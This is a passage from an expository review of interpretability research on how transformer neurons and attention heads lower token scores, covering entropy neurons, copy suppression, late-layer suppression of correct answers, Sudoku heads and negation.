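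Direct logit attribution would miss most of this effect, since it also holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed. The same problem affects attention heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the method's estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads with the results of subtracting each head's output from the final sum and recalculating LayerNorm. For the correct token's logit, the average error was 49% of the average size of a head's effect.

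### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern, to varying degrees, in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, LLaMA2 7B, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In Pythia and Gemma, much of these neurons' effect must therefore come from changing the logits relative to one another.

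Dropout may explain part of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, identical except that one was trained with dropout. That version had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. This gave it a clearer null space for entropy neurons to write into. The comparison covers one small model and measures the null space, not the neurons.

Large weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) found neurons in Llama-3-8B that write mostly into the null space but have smaller output weights than other neurons. Studies that search only among neurons with large weights could miss these.

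*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* uses such a search. It concludes from the overlap described earlier and the neurons' similar weights that entropy neurons can't explain why further training changes a model's confidence. This evidence rules out the explanation that training replaces or rewrites these neurons, but the same neurons could still activate more or less strongly after training.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

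If entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm, they should stop working without it. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced its divisor with a constant, one place at a time, while training the models further so they could adjust.

In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons had the strongest signs of being entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed. Ablating any of them increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence that the neurons act through LayerNorm's divisor, because they were still present after the removal and only the divisor no longer changed with their output.

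The altered model was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019. Losing neurons that reduce confidence would be expected to make the model more confident, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause. The extra training may also have contributed, since it weakened the entropy neurons even in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

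On OpenWebText, average loss was only slightly higher for GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm (2.764) than for the control (2.739). A model can therefore predict text almost as well without working entropy neurons if it has a chance to adjust, although it is less well calibrated.

### Neurons that adjust for how common tokens are

When a model is highly uncertain about the next token, a sensible guess is to give each token a probability close to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's higher-entropy predictions are closer to the token frequencies in its training data. They then looked for neurons that control the distance between the model's predictions and those frequencies.

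If fₜ is the frequency of token t, they defined a direction in the space of logits by

vₜ = ln fₜ − average of ln f over all tokens

Adding 0.1 times this vector, v, to the logits raises a token's logit by 0.69 relative to that of a token 1,000 times rarer, which doubles its odds against the rarer token. Subtracting the same amount halves those odds. Stolfo and colleagues call a neuron that acts largely by shifting the logits along v a token frequency neuron. They identified these neurons by ablating neurons in the final layer while holding the logits' component along v at its original value, and measuring how much smaller the change in loss was than under ordinary ablation.

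A token frequency neuron changes the logits directly and can alter their order, which an entropy neuron does not do. Unlike L10H7, it adjusts a token's logit according to the token's frequency in the training data, whether or not the token has appeared in the text.

When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M is more active, the model becomes less confident and its output moves closer to the token frequencies. Surprisingly, the neuron does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so lowering them brings the output closer to the frequencies.

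Outlier dimensions, entries of a model's internal vectors that take extreme values, are a plausible source of such a bias in some models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic (2025)* found that these entries favoured frequent tokens regardless of context in five of eight models. A neuron that lowers the logits of common tokens could correct for this when a rarer word fits the context better, but nobody seems to have tested whether such neurons interact with outlier dimensions.

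Two related studies selected neurons by their effect on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization (2025)* ablated neurons in the last MLP layer and found a small group with an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens. Some of these neurons boost rare tokens and others suppress them. A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization (2025)*, used a narrower definition of rare tokens and excluded the very rarest, which behaved inconsistently. But a large change in loss on rare tokens isn't enough to identify a token frequency neuron, because an entropy neuron can also change the probability of every rare token.

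### Holding back confidence in repeated text

Repeated text is a good test of confidence because a model can predict most of it by copying. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token sequence. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply during the second half, as expected of a model with working induction heads. Four of the six entropy neurons also changed activation considerably.

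To measure these neurons' effect, researchers capped each one's activation in the second half of the sequence at its average in the first half. Capping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by as much as 70% at a single point in the sequence. Capping two of the others slightly increased the entropy, so not every entropy neuron reduces confidence in this setting.

The neuron makes predictions worse in this experiment because copying is always correct in the second half. It helps on text where a confident prediction may be wrong. In one ordinary passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake. Across ordinary text, it slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented some very large losses on wrong ones. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same trade-off.

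The effect is smaller on natural repetition. In 1,000 web texts that each contained a repeated run of six tokens, limiting the activation of neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was most active at the start of a repeat and then became less active. This would be useful after a second "Mr.", for instance, when it is still unclear whether the same surname will follow.

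Induction heads control these neurons, mostly indirectly. Stolfo and colleagues made induction heads in GPT-2 Small attend only to the first token, which largely switches them off. Doing this to head L5H1 alone reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains little information about which token the head was copying, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

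Copy suppression by L10H7 depends on which token the model is about to repeat, while 11.2378 needs only a signal that the model is relying on repetition. The signal probably reaches the neuron through other components, since the induction heads contributed little directly to five of the six entropy neurons. The signal also isn't sufficient alone, because adding the induction heads' average output in the first half of the sequence, where nothing had yet repeated, had little effect on the neurons.

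Token frequency neurons can also raise confidence. In Pythia 410M, limiting three of them during repetition increased the output entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. One of the three, neuron 23.417, reduces confidence on ordinary text, though.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons also suppress copying from a prompt that contradicts what the model has learned. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the model answered "Italy", "France" or something else. They then replaced the activations of the last layer's entropy neurons with their averages.

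In Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of the answers based on learned knowledge switched to the false claim, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. Answers that matched neither source switched more often, at 2.5% compared with 0.3%. The reported shifts towards copying in other models were 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. The total share of changed answers was higher than for about 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only about 91% in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

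The effects are small, and shrinking the logits can't fully explain them. The models in this experiment always gave their most likely token, which stays the same when all the logits shrink equally. The switched answers must come from something else, such as the part of the neurons' output that changes the logits relative to one another. The experiment is evidence that these neurons slightly inhibit copying, but not that they do so by reducing confidence across all tokens.

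### Neurons that lower particular tokens

Many neurons in late layers target particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see how the neuron would change each logit. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a few related tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged, while suppression neurons lower the logits of a few tokens. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050, and another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. They also found partition neurons, which raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. One such split is between tokens with a leading space and tokens without one.

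They classified neurons automatically using two statistics of the changes in the logits. High kurtosis means that the logits of a few tokens change far more than the rest. The skew then gives the direction of those changes, positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

In all five GPT-2 Medium models, trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, until the mix shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons in the final layers. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for embedding and unembedding.

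Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is most active when a year is about to appear. This is what one would expect if the neuron corrects overconfidence, since doing so can help even where a year is usually correct.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens together produce a better calibrated estimate than any of them could alone. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show that the model was overconfident when the suppression neurons were active.

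*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to more models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

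Lad and colleagues hypothesize that models work in four stages, the last of which they call residual sharpening. In this stage, suppression neurons may remove features that the model no longer needs, lower unsuitable tokens or adjust the confidence of the final prediction. Lowering the alternatives to the leading token reduces entropy and makes the model more confident, while lowering the leading token itself has the opposite effect. When measured with the logit lens, entropy sometimes rises in Pythia's last layers, which suggests that this stage partly serves to reduce overconfidence in those models. Researchers can't tell these functions apart just by counting suppression neurons.

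They also trained a simple classifier for each of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell from the neuron's activation whether the next token would end in "ing". The best classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model's top prediction. The comparison favours the classifiers because they choose between two options, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. But the result supports the finding that suppression neurons respond when the tokens they suppress are likely to come next.

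Evidence from newer models is limited. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality (2025)* examines prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B and notes that they tend to appear in the last layers there too. OLMo has gated neurons, whose activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect, so a neuron classified as suppressing by Gurnee and colleagues' test can also promote the same tokens.

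*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models (2026)* applied the classification to models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, prediction and suppression neurons are mainly in the final layers, which run only once, after the repeated block. In one model, Ouro, these neurons also appear inside the repeated block, so the shift towards suppression can also occur in layers that run more than once.

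### Removing the current token

Some neurons lower a token's score much earlier, before the model's prediction is settled. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, it found neurons that activate almost only when the current token is one of a small group, usually forms of the same word. The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors.

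One detector activates on "weather". Its output vector points towards "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and away from "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors point away from the tokens that activate them.

A likely reason is that the residual stream begins as a representation of the current token but must end as a prediction of the next one. If the current token's representation is not removed, it could keep raising that token's logit. Voita and colleagues argue that the detectors remove it explicitly, rather than leaving later additions to outweigh it.

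This is closer to erasure than to copy suppression. A "weather" detector responds to the word in the input, and there is no evidence that it responds to a prediction that "weather" will come next. Many layers also follow these neurons, so their output direction is weaker evidence about the final logits than a last-layer neuron's would be.

### Promotion and elimination in MLP layers

These findings qualify an influential account of MLP (feed-forward) layers. Geva and colleagues argued in 2022 that these layers build predictions by promoting concepts in the vocabulary, so the model predicts the right token mainly because the layers raise its score, not because they eliminate the alternatives. Voita and colleagues point out that earlier work interpreted neurons through the tokens whose scores they raised most. Such an analysis would describe the "weather" detector as promoting "patterns" and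 miss its effect on "weather".

Gurnee and colleagues argue that late MLP layers suppress tokens as well as promote them. In their layer counts, prediction neurons become more common over most of the second half of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them only near the end, which suggests that the balance depends on depth. A study that averaged over all layers could therefore find mostly promotion without contradicting the shift at the end.

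The counts don't measure how much each process contributes to a prediction, because a neuron that rarely activates counts the same as one that activates on half of all tokens. A better comparison would add up how much the neurons in each layer raise and lower the leading candidates on ordinary text. It would also need to include the divisor in LayerNorm, because otherwise it would miss most of what entropy neurons do in models such as GPT-2 Small.

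## Late layers that lower the correct answer

Researchers have found late layers that lower the score of the correct answer when a model recalls a fact or counts the letters in a word, even though suppression in late layers can reduce the average loss on ordinary text. A similar conflict arises when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. The higher loss on such prompts may result from a rule that helps on average, but to show this, researchers also have to measure how much the rule helps on other prompts.

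### Recalling a capital city

When GPT-2 Small completes "As we all know, the capital of France is", "Paris" is a stronger candidate before the last layer than after it. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to track the correct capital's probability on 225 prompts, built from 15 templates and 15 countries. The average probability was 32.9% before the last layer, 13.4% after that layer's attention heads and 5.5% after its MLP.

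Lv and colleagues call this an "anti-overconfidence mechanism" and attribute it to two parts of the layer. Most of the attention heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and many of them make common tokens such as "the" and "and" more probable. This lowers the probability of "Paris" without targeting it. The MLP then lowers that probability further.

To study the MLP, they approximated its output m as a weighted sum of what had reached it, plus a constant vector b:

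m ≈ b + Σₕ wₕ·aₕ + w·r

Here aₕ is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the residual stream entering the layer, and the weights are fitted. They propose that b moves the prediction away from the right answer and towards an "average" token, which is the mean of all unembedding directions weighted by token frequency. Since b is the same for every prompt, it can at most lower capitals as a group, and can't single out "Paris" in one prompt and "Rome" in another, as copy suppression would.

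The evidence for this direction is mixed. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, b had cosine similarities of 0.976 and 0.661 with the predicted direction, but only after Lv and colleagues projected it onto the plane containing the correct answer and the average token. A random vector projected onto that plane would score at least 0.976 about 7% of the time and at least 0.661 about 27% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, b pointed towards the average token (0.933) but not clearly away from the correct answer. Lv and colleagues call the hypothesis about the last MLP "anecdotal".

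Their interventions are better evidence, because they change the model's actual output. Making the last layer's heads attend only to the final position raised the capital's probability in GPT-2 Small from 5.5% to 15.5%. Subtracting b as well raised it to 25.9%. The table gives the capital's average probability in this and other cases:

| Model and prompt | Before the last layer | After it | After it, with the intervention |
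|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, no example | 32.9% | 5.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, one example | 74.8% | 31.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, two examples | 77.6% | 44.3% | 70.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, no example | 46.3% | 29.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama-2 7B chat, no example | 70.8% | 76.6% | 87.2% |

An "example" is an earlier sentence that gives another country's capital. For the Llama-2 models, the intervention only subtracted b, because their last attention heads raise the capital's probability. In the chat version, the heads raise it by more than the MLP lowers it. In Lv and colleagues' results, only the MLP's part of the mechanism extends to Llama-2, though they describe the mechanism as universal. They also found suppression in OPT-1.3B, where the capital's probability fell from about 70% to 40%, almost entirely in the MLP.

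The study reports probabilities, not how often the models answered correctly, and a higher probability for the right answer needn't mean higher accuracy. In GPT-2 Small, the main wrong candidate is the name of the country. The last layer lowered the capital's probability, but it lowered the country's by a larger factor, from an average of 28.6% to 2.0%. The capital was therefore 1.1 times as likely as the country before the layer and 2.8 times as likely after it. With both interventions, the capital was only 1.8 times as likely, because the country's probability rose to 14.6%.

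L10H7 and L11H10 seem to contribute little to the capital's lower probability. On these prompts, they mostly lower the probability of the country's name, which is a wrong answer. When Lv and colleagues replaced the two heads' outputs with averages, the country's probability recovered somewhat and the capital's barely changed. Copy suppression would predict this, since the prompt contains the country's name but not the capital's.

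### Whether the model is too unsure of the capital

Lv and colleagues argue that the mechanism exists because moving every prediction towards common tokens should protect the model from the large losses that confident mistakes cause. They didn't test this explanation, and doing so would require measuring the loss on ordinary text with the mechanism switched off.

"Paris" is the right answer, but it is not always the next word. A text may continue "the capital of France is" with "not" or "a", and without an example GPT-2 Small often favours "not". The model originally gives "Paris" a probability of 5.5%, compared with 25.9% after the intervention. If the other tokens split the remaining probability in the same proportions in both cases, the original prediction has the lower expected loss when the capital comes next in fewer than about 14% of such texts. I don't know how often it does, and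 the study doesn't report a figure.

The evidence that the last layer makes the prediction worse is stronger when the prompt contains an example. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 47%, and after a sentence such as "The capital of Italy is Rome", the next word is very likely to be a capital, so the reduction from 74.8% to 31.4% is probably harmful. A correction that suits ordinary text but adapts too little to the prompt would be expected to have this effect, though a badly fitted correction with no average benefit could produce the same numbers.

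### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that when models count letters, they often compute the correct count, but components in the last two layers then suppress it.

The tests covered 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. These were two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, with a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions for each size. The 10,000 prompts resembled "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers were split equally between 1, 2 and 3. Each model had to answer with its next token, without first working through the letters. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1", while the Llama base models gave all three about equally often.

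To test whether the models had the information they needed, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the count from internal vectors. They used a separate probe for each letter and layer, and no word appeared in both the training and test data. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers, including on prompts that the model answered incorrectly. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%, so some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions.

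The probes are good evidence that the models represent spelling, but weaker evidence that they count. A probe trained only on the letter "i" can work even if the model doesn't identify which letter the question is about. The probe could also learn to derive the count from the model's representation of the word's spelling, even if the model never does so. Using different words for training and testing rules out memorised answers, but the probe could still be deriving the count itself.

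For the suppression itself, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens at successive points in the network and measured

gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the correct answer

They averaged this gap over about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, and treated an increase as suppression of the correct answer.

| Component | Increase in the gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Increase in the gap, Llama-3.2-3B |
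|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

This measure can't distinguish suppression of the correct answer from promotion of a wrong one. Suppose the last layer raises the probability of the wrong answer "1" from 20% to 50% and that of the correct answer "2" from 15% to 30%. The gap grows from 5 to 20 points, even though the correct answer became twice as likely. Including only cases where the model answers incorrectly adds a bias, because the gap must then be positive at the end. It therefore tends to grow in whichever layers determine the answer, whether or not any component suppresses the correct one.

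Activation patching provides some independent evidence. Datta and colleagues changed the word or the letter in a prompt, ran the altered version, and inserted one component's output from the original run. If Δ is the logit of the original prompt's correct count minus the average logit of its two main rivals, the share of the original preference that this restores is

(Δ patched − Δ altered) / (Δ original − Δ altered)

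The share was about −10% to −15% for L32H4, a late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B. The head's original output therefore made the model less likely to give the correct count, as a suppressing head's output would. No head stood out as carrying the letter information to the end of the prompt.

None of these methods removes the late components and checks whether the model then counts correctly. If averaging out their output raised accuracy well above 33%, the claim that they override a correct answer would be much more convincing. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns, but the evidence for them has the same limitations. Instruction-tuned models scored around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2".

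Datta and colleagues describe the fixed answers as a degenerate strategy and don't test whether it helps elsewhere. It might help, because a letter that appears in an English word usually appears only once. A late layer that favours "1" could therefore reduce the loss on ordinary text but fail on a test where "2" and "3" are equally common. This explanation fits Qwen and Gemma better than Llama, whose answers show no preference for "1".

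### A learned fact against a claim in the prompt

L10H7 and L11H10 have a much clearer role when a prompt contradicts something GPT-2 Small has learned. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose 10,000 cases in which the model gave the true answer without the false claim. When the claim was included, the model ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time. "Google" is arguably the right answer here, since the prompt says "Redefine".

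The heads that most strongly raise the logit of "Google" include L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the three name movers from the name task. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Google", but they lower its logit more than any other heads do, by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. These two heads supply about 70% of the total contribution from heads that favour "Apple" over "Google", without raising the logit of "Apple". Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

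Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads by multiplying their attention weight on the false answer by 5. They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and each head wrote five times as much from that position. The share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 Small. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%.

The same heads also suppress true claims, so this improvement does not show that they recognise false ones. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", the share of true answers fell steadily as the multiplier increased. In GPT-2 Small, it was below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. In Pythia 6.9B, it also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and the other answers were mostly "the"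 or "also".

The heads therefore suppress a copied answer whether it is true or false. This suppression favours the learned fact in the original experiment only because the copied answer is false.

The amount of strengthening also matters. Campregher and colleagues repeated the original experiment in GPT-2 Small with a range of multipliers:

| Multiplier | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
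| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

With a multiplier of 100, the model became unstable and mostly gave neither answer. Applying multipliers of up to 10 to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect, so the improvement depends on these two heads.

Much of the improvement in GPT-2 Small, however, comes from copying the answer from the prompt rather than recalling it. In 62% of its prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers matched neither candidate. Suppressing "Google" only lets the next strongest candidate become the top prediction, and that candidate is often another word the model can copy. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was much smaller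 in Pythia 6.9B, where strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40% even when the subject didn't contain the answer.

The larger model's heads are also more specialised. L20H18, one of the three that Ortu and colleagues strengthened in Pythia 6.9B, has a large effect when the answer is a place or a language but very little effect when it is an organisation. The description "suppresses any copied token" therefore fits the two heads in GPT-2 Small better than those in Pythia. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results in both models but found the heads in Llama 3.1 8B to be far less specialised.

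McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7's direct effect raises the loss on web text, so the head helps on average. When it lowers a true answer that the prompt has just stated, this therefore seems to be a side effect of a generally useful rule. That result applies only to the head at its normal strength. A head with five times the output may well suppress repeated words too strongly on ordinary text, but neither Ortu and colleagues nor Campregher and colleagues tested this. There is also no similar measurement for the three Pythia heads.

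### Irrelevant text before a question

The correct answer can also lose score when no component is pushing against it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin":

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
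| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers the correct answer almost as much as the false claim does, although it mentions no competing capital. Copy suppression can't be the direct cause, because "Berlin" doesn't appear in the sentence.

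Kukreja and colleagues studied this effect in five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL. They found heads that copy words from the irrelevant text to the final position. When they changed the input to such a head at one word and kept its attention fixed, its output moved towards the new word. Copying raises the logit of "computers", which by itself would lower the probability of "Berlin" but not its logit.

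To explain the fall in the logit, the researchers looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the correct answer when it was present. They then split each head's output into P, the part from the irrelevant text, and U, the part from everywhere else. P raised the logits of words such as "computers" and had almost no average effect on the correct answer. The loss came from U, because the heads took less from the question when the irrelevant text was present.

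This is a change in where heads attend, as with the S-inhibition heads in the name task, not a subtraction from a logit. Kukreja and colleagues selected these heads because their support for the right answer fell, so the fall isn't a finding. The division into P and U is informative, though it covers only the heads' direct effects.

They also tested whether the harm comes from a process that helps with other prompts. They replaced the output of all the attention heads in a block of middle layers with the output from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41–90% of the lost logit. When the preceding text contained the answer, the same replacement removed 45–87% of the benefit. The middle layers therefore seem to handle both kinds of text in much the same way, and at least part of the harm from irrelevant text is a side effect of the process that lets the model use helpful text.

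A narrower intervention avoids most of this cost. Kukreja and colleagues prevented about ten heads in each model from attending to the irrelevant text from the final position. If a is the attention a head had given to that text, its output changes from P + U to

U / (1 − a)

This removes what the head took from the irrelevant text and strengthens what it takes from elsewhere. Across four arithmetic and question-answering benchmarks, it recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 31%, probably because some of them also attended to useful information. On these tasks, the smaller set's attention to the preceding text seems to have lowered accuracy and helped little, but the tests don't measure what those heads contribute on ordinary text.

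## Suppression that the task requires: Sudoku, negation and forbidden words

In most of the cases so far, a component lowers a token's logit because other components have raised it too far, but in some tasks ruling tokens out is part of finding the answer. A Sudoku solver has to exclude every digit already in the row, and a model told not to say "California" has to exclude that word however well it fits. These tasks also test how separate raising and lowering logits are, since a component that excludes one answer could favour the alternatives at the same time.

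### Sudoku heads that raise and lower

In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The model's vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, each of which puts one digit in one cell, such as a 3 in row 2, column 5. The trained model solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

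Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or a group of three columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied direct logit attribution to these heads on 6,400 puzzles, at the point where the clues end and the solution begins. One of the heads attends to the middle three columns. Suppose the clues put a 3 in column 5 but no 7. On average, the head then has these effects:

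| Placement | Effect on its logit |
|---|---|
| 3 in any cell of column 5 | lowers it |
| 3 in column 4 or column 6 | raises it slightly |
| 7 in any cell of column 5 | raises it |

All three effects fit the rules of Sudoku. Columns 4 to 6 contain three boxes, and each box needs its own 3. If the 3 in column 5 is in the top box, the 3s in the middle and bottom boxes have to go in columns 4 and 6. Heads that attend to rows and boxes also lower the logits of digits already present and raise those of absent digits.

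One head can both suppress the digits already in a column and promote the missing ones, because its OV circuit can lower some logits while raising others. Suppose that attending fully to a clue lowers the logit of its own digit in that column by 4 and raises the logit of every other digit there by 1. If the column contains a 3, a 5 and an 8, and the head gives each a third of its attention, the logit of 3 changes by (−4 + 1 + 1)/3, or about −0.7. The logit of 7 rises by 1, without the head having to detect that 7 is missing. The real heads may work differently, since earlier layers have already added information at the positions they read. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't fully explain how the heads select those positions.

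To check that the heads matter to the model's output, they replaced three heads' outputs with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured the logits of illegal placements, in which the digit already appears in the head's region, and compared them with a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in. The heads are numbered from one here:

| Head | Region | Change in illegal placements in the region | Change in the comparison region |
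|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head therefore lowers illegal placements in its own region and has little effect elsewhere. But this experiment can't establish that the heads also raise absent digits. Suppose a head directly changes a placement's logit by −s when the digit is present and by +r when it is absent, and the digit is present in a share p of puzzles. Replacing the head's output with its average then raises the logit of an illegal placement by

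(1 − p)·(r + s)

With p at 0.3, a head that subtracts 2 when the digit is present and adds nothing when it is absent gives a change of 1.4. So does a head that subtracts 1 and adds 1. The only evidence that the head raises logits comes from direct logit attribution. Even there, the split between raising and lowering is partly a matter of convention, because a constant amount for each placement, the same in every puzzle, could be moved between the head and another component without changing the model's predictions. Wherever that constant is assigned, the head's contribution to a placement's logit is higher when the digit is absent than when it is present.

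In copy suppression, a head such as L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of a token that is already in the text, whereas a Sudoku head that reads a 3 in row 2 of a column lowers the logits for a 3 in all the other rows of that column. In the Sudoku model's unembedding, placements that share a digit and a row, column or box have similar directions, so a head can lower the logits of a whole group of placements by writing a single vector.

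Kniazev and Fijalkow also linked this lowering to directions in the residual stream that indicate whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box. They changed the three directions relevant to the model's preferred placement as though that digit had already been placed. After layer 4, this lowered the placement's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The new top choice was still a valid move on the original board about three quarters of the time, so the change seems to exclude one placement without disrupting the rest of the model's calculation.

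The last layer then raises logits. When a cell has only one possible digit, that digit already ranks first among the cell's nine placements before the final MLP in 98.8% of cases. In that MLP, 91 neurons respond to such cells, and each neuron raises the logits of all nine placements for its cell by nearly the same amount. Replacing the relevant neurons' activations with their averages lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The neurons therefore determine which cell the model fills, and earlier components, including the region heads, determine the digit.

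These results come from one small model trained only on Sudoku. They show that the same head can raise some logits and lower others, but Sudoku has unusually fixed rules. A digit in a column always excludes that digit from the rest of the column, whereas an earlier "love" in ordinary text only sometimes makes another "love" unlikely.

### Building the negated concept

Negation is a less regular form of exclusion. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could raise the logits of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues call this suppression in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026). They contrast it with construction, in which the model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that directly raises words such as "mammal". They found evidence for both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with more for construction.

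Zhou and colleagues used 648 negated prompts, each with a matching positive version. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian", so information about "not" reaches the negated phrase early. To find out which layers move the combined information to the end of the prompt, they made attention heads at the final position attend only to the first token and to itself. Doing this around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy.

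The logit lens then showed which tokens the attention output in layers 10 to 18 raised and lowered most. For "not a gas", the output raised "solid", and for "not in Asia" it raised "America". When the negated concept was "Europe", it lowered "Europeans" and "european". Another language model labelled the ten tokens raised most and the ten lowered most. By its labels, the raised tokens included one related to the negated phrase in at least one layer for more than 80% of prompts, and the lowered tokens included one related to the original concept for more than 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

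The two effects add together. If the attention output raises the logit of "solid" by 1 and lowers the logit of "gas" by 0.5, the gap between them moves by 1.5 in favour of "solid".

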